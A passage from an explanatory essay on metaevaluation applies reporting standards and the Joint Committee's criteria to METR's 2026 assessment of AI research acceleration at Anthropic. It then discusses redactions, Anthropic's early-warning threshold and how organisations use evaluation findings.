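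Such percentages depend on who does the rating. In her doctoral research (2009), Lori Wingate had many people rate the same evaluations against the Joint Committee's standards and found that they generally agreed little. Even a fairly high rate of agreement can arise by chance. If two raters each pass 80% of evaluations at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A client who wants a trustworthy metaevaluation should therefore have at least two people rate the evaluation separately and publish where they differed and why, since the written reasons will usually be more useful than the ratings.

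### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

AI researchers have begun to write standards too, most of them narrower than the Joint Committee's. STREAM, published in 2025, covers how companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. A company should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, and how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability. It should also report the results with their uncertainty, compare them with a baseline such as human performance, and explain how it interpreted them. Following STREAM doesn't guarantee a good test, but it lets outsiders see when a test is poor.

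In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It is voluntary and covers defining the objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to any subject, but only to tests that a computer can run and score, so it doesn't cover an uplift study or a team of experts trying to break a model's safeguards. For randomised trials, evaluators can use the 33 guidelines for AI trials.

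The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has worked on the more basic problem that people report the same test differently. In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another. Both programs used the same questions, but one scored the model's choice of answer letter, while the other compared the probabilities of the complete answers. A reader with only the two scores might think one came from a much better model. In 2026 the coalition introduced Every Eval Ever, a common format for recording a result together with the settings that produced it. The format can reveal such differences, but people still have to decide which setting suits their purpose.

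Evidence on compliance is patchy. In a 2025 paper, researchers in the coalition examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. They concluded that developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Bean and colleagues similarly found that only 16% of benchmark papers used error estimates or statistical tests. But both groups mostly studied documents written before these standards existed, so their findings don't show whether the standards have helped.

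The AI standards correspond mainly to the Joint Committee's accuracy and documentation standards. They seldom cover whether anyone needed the result, whether it arrived in time or whose values determined the pass mark. An evaluator of an AI system should therefore use STREAM or NIST's guidance for the technical details and the Joint Committee's list for the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

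On 5 November 2026, METR published its conclusions about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The report is a good subject for metaevaluation because its main conclusion matters a great deal and outsiders can check little of the evidence.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI makes AI research faster, the resulting models may speed it up further, and dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

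The work ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of algorithms' efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

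#### What METR concluded

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores created by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been improving on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.7 times in the system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

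METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the interval for the index because it also reflects doubts not covered by the statistics, such as whether the index measures the right thing.

METR describes considerable uncertainty and internal disagreement, and attributes the estimate of a doubling to "most" of those who worked on the project. "Most" could mean six people out of ten or nine out of ten, which would justify different degrees of confidence. Publishing each person's estimate would have been more informative and would probably have revealed none of Anthropic's secrets.

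They were more confident in ruling out one possible cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training. They also found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but they placed little confidence in this finding because their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR submitted about 100 pages and reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than it should for a question of this importance.

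Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible for a description of a training method, but harder to apply to a bare number, such as the share of staff who thought a bottleneck was near. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions were of each kind.

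#### Rating it against six standards

Using Stufflebeam's labels but not his checkpoints, a metaevaluator might rate the public report as follows.

| Standard | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Excellent | Governments need to know the pace of progress, and outsiders can't measure it from released models |
| Conflicts of interests | Good | METR took no payment and disclosed Anthropic's rights over the text, but it depends on AI companies for access |
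| Valid information | Good | METR had rich internal data, but its main index covers only tasks that are easy to mark |
| Explicit evaluation reasoning | Fair | Readers can follow the argument from the index, but not from the evidence METR relied on most |
| Transparency and disclosure | Fair | METR described its conclusions, limits and missing evidence, but Anthropic removed key findings |
| External metaevaluation | Poor | Nobody outside the two organisations can check the redacted evidence |

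The rating for conflicts of interests could be lower. METR is funded by donations, and according to its *Updates*, the projects its recent donors are paying for include tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This gives METR some interest in finding that the process has begun. However, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they hoped to see. Anthropic's interests are also mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and news of a doubled pace might both please investors and alarm regulators.

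On validity, METR lists reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index may exaggerate progress because Anthropic's models might have improved less on messy work that can't be marked automatically. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models have become. These errors needn't cancel out, so the range from 1.3 to 3 is a better summary than "twice".

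The two "fair" ratings and the "poor" one result mostly from Anthropic's terms, which METR accepted and disclosed. The Joint Committee's standard on disclosure makes an exception where full disclosure would violate legal obligations, so METR may well have complied with it. Readers still lack the withheld evidence, even if there was a good reason to withhold it. Anthropic could improve the last rating without publishing anything by letting a second evaluator read the 100 pages and report whether METR's conclusions follow from them. Thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

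### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI research at a sustained twofold acceleration of progress attributable to AI. METR's finding of a doubled pace is not equivalent to that threshold, although the two sound similar.

METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. The threshold concerns only the speedup that AI caused, so the relevant comparison is with how fast Anthropic would be progressing now without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic made this comparison in August, saying its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

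Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. We can use this share to estimate roughly how much AI multiplies the pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the multiplier is 3/1.4, or about 2.1, which is above the threshold. If the pace has risen by only 30%, the multiplier is about 1.2.

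This calculation may understate AI's effect, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. If AI made them 20% faster then, today's pace without any AI would be 1.2/1.2, or 1.0, and AI would be exactly doubling it. So a modest assumption about 2024 is enough to change the conclusion.

The acceleration must also be sustained. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's contribution may have become large only recently. A doubling that began in August would be weaker evidence of a lasting change than one that had continued for a year.

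Staff surveys can't settle how much AI raises productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR treats the Anthropic polls as very weak evidence, which is sensible because experienced programmers badly misjudged their own time savings in its earlier trial.

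Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company as a whole could be progressing less than twice as fast. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The project still takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. Similarly, a commenter on a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa says that faster coding lets their product development team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

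#### Just below two

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

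"Not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading, though it may have been true. The estimate was uncertain by at least several tenths, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 was not meaningful, and a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff did. Scripps News reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

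In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

The evidence doesn't prove Cotra right, but the estimates fall on both sides of 2. As with Astra's unclear cyber results, it is safer to treat the threshold as crossed until Anthropic can show otherwise.

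### Do people use good evaluations?

An evaluation can meet all 30 standards and still have no effect. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how evaluations are used from the 1970s on, found that officials seldom act directly on a report's recommendations (*instrumental use*). More often, findings from many studies slowly change how people think about a problem (*conceptual use*). Conceptual use is real but hard to measure, and evaluators whose recommendations were not followed can too easily claim it.

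Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied instrumental use in 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications, such as rewording a letter to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, even though they had chosen to run the trials and the changes were cheap. The strength of the evidence only weakly predicted adoption. The strongest predictor was whether the city had already been sending the communication before the trial. Cities adopted the change in about two-thirds of those cases, but in only about one in eight when the trial had introduced a new communication. A new communication needed a budget and a person to send it, whereas someone already had the job of sending an existing one.

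Evidence influences officials who receive it in a usable form. In an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The policy was simple and brought in money, though, so the experiment may not show how mayors would respond to evidence against a popular programme.

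DARE sent police officers into American schools to warn children about drugs. Evaluators repeatedly found that it had little or no effect on drug use, but many schools kept it for years anyway. Weiss and colleagues (2005) found that some districts finally dropped it partly because a federal rule required districts that wanted federal money for drug prevention to choose programmes supported by evidence. Weiss called this *imposed use*. It works quickly, but a district may then pick any programme on the approved list, even one with weak evidence.

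No such rule obliges Anthropic to act on METR's findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By August, Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its own assessment of AI's effect on its research. METR's criticism may have contributed, but the reason Anthropic gave was that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

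McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, together with new safety and security measures. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but a company can agree with an evaluator without acting on the evaluation. Anthropic will have used the evaluation if it states whether it has crossed the threshold, explains how it decided, and changes something because of the evaluation.
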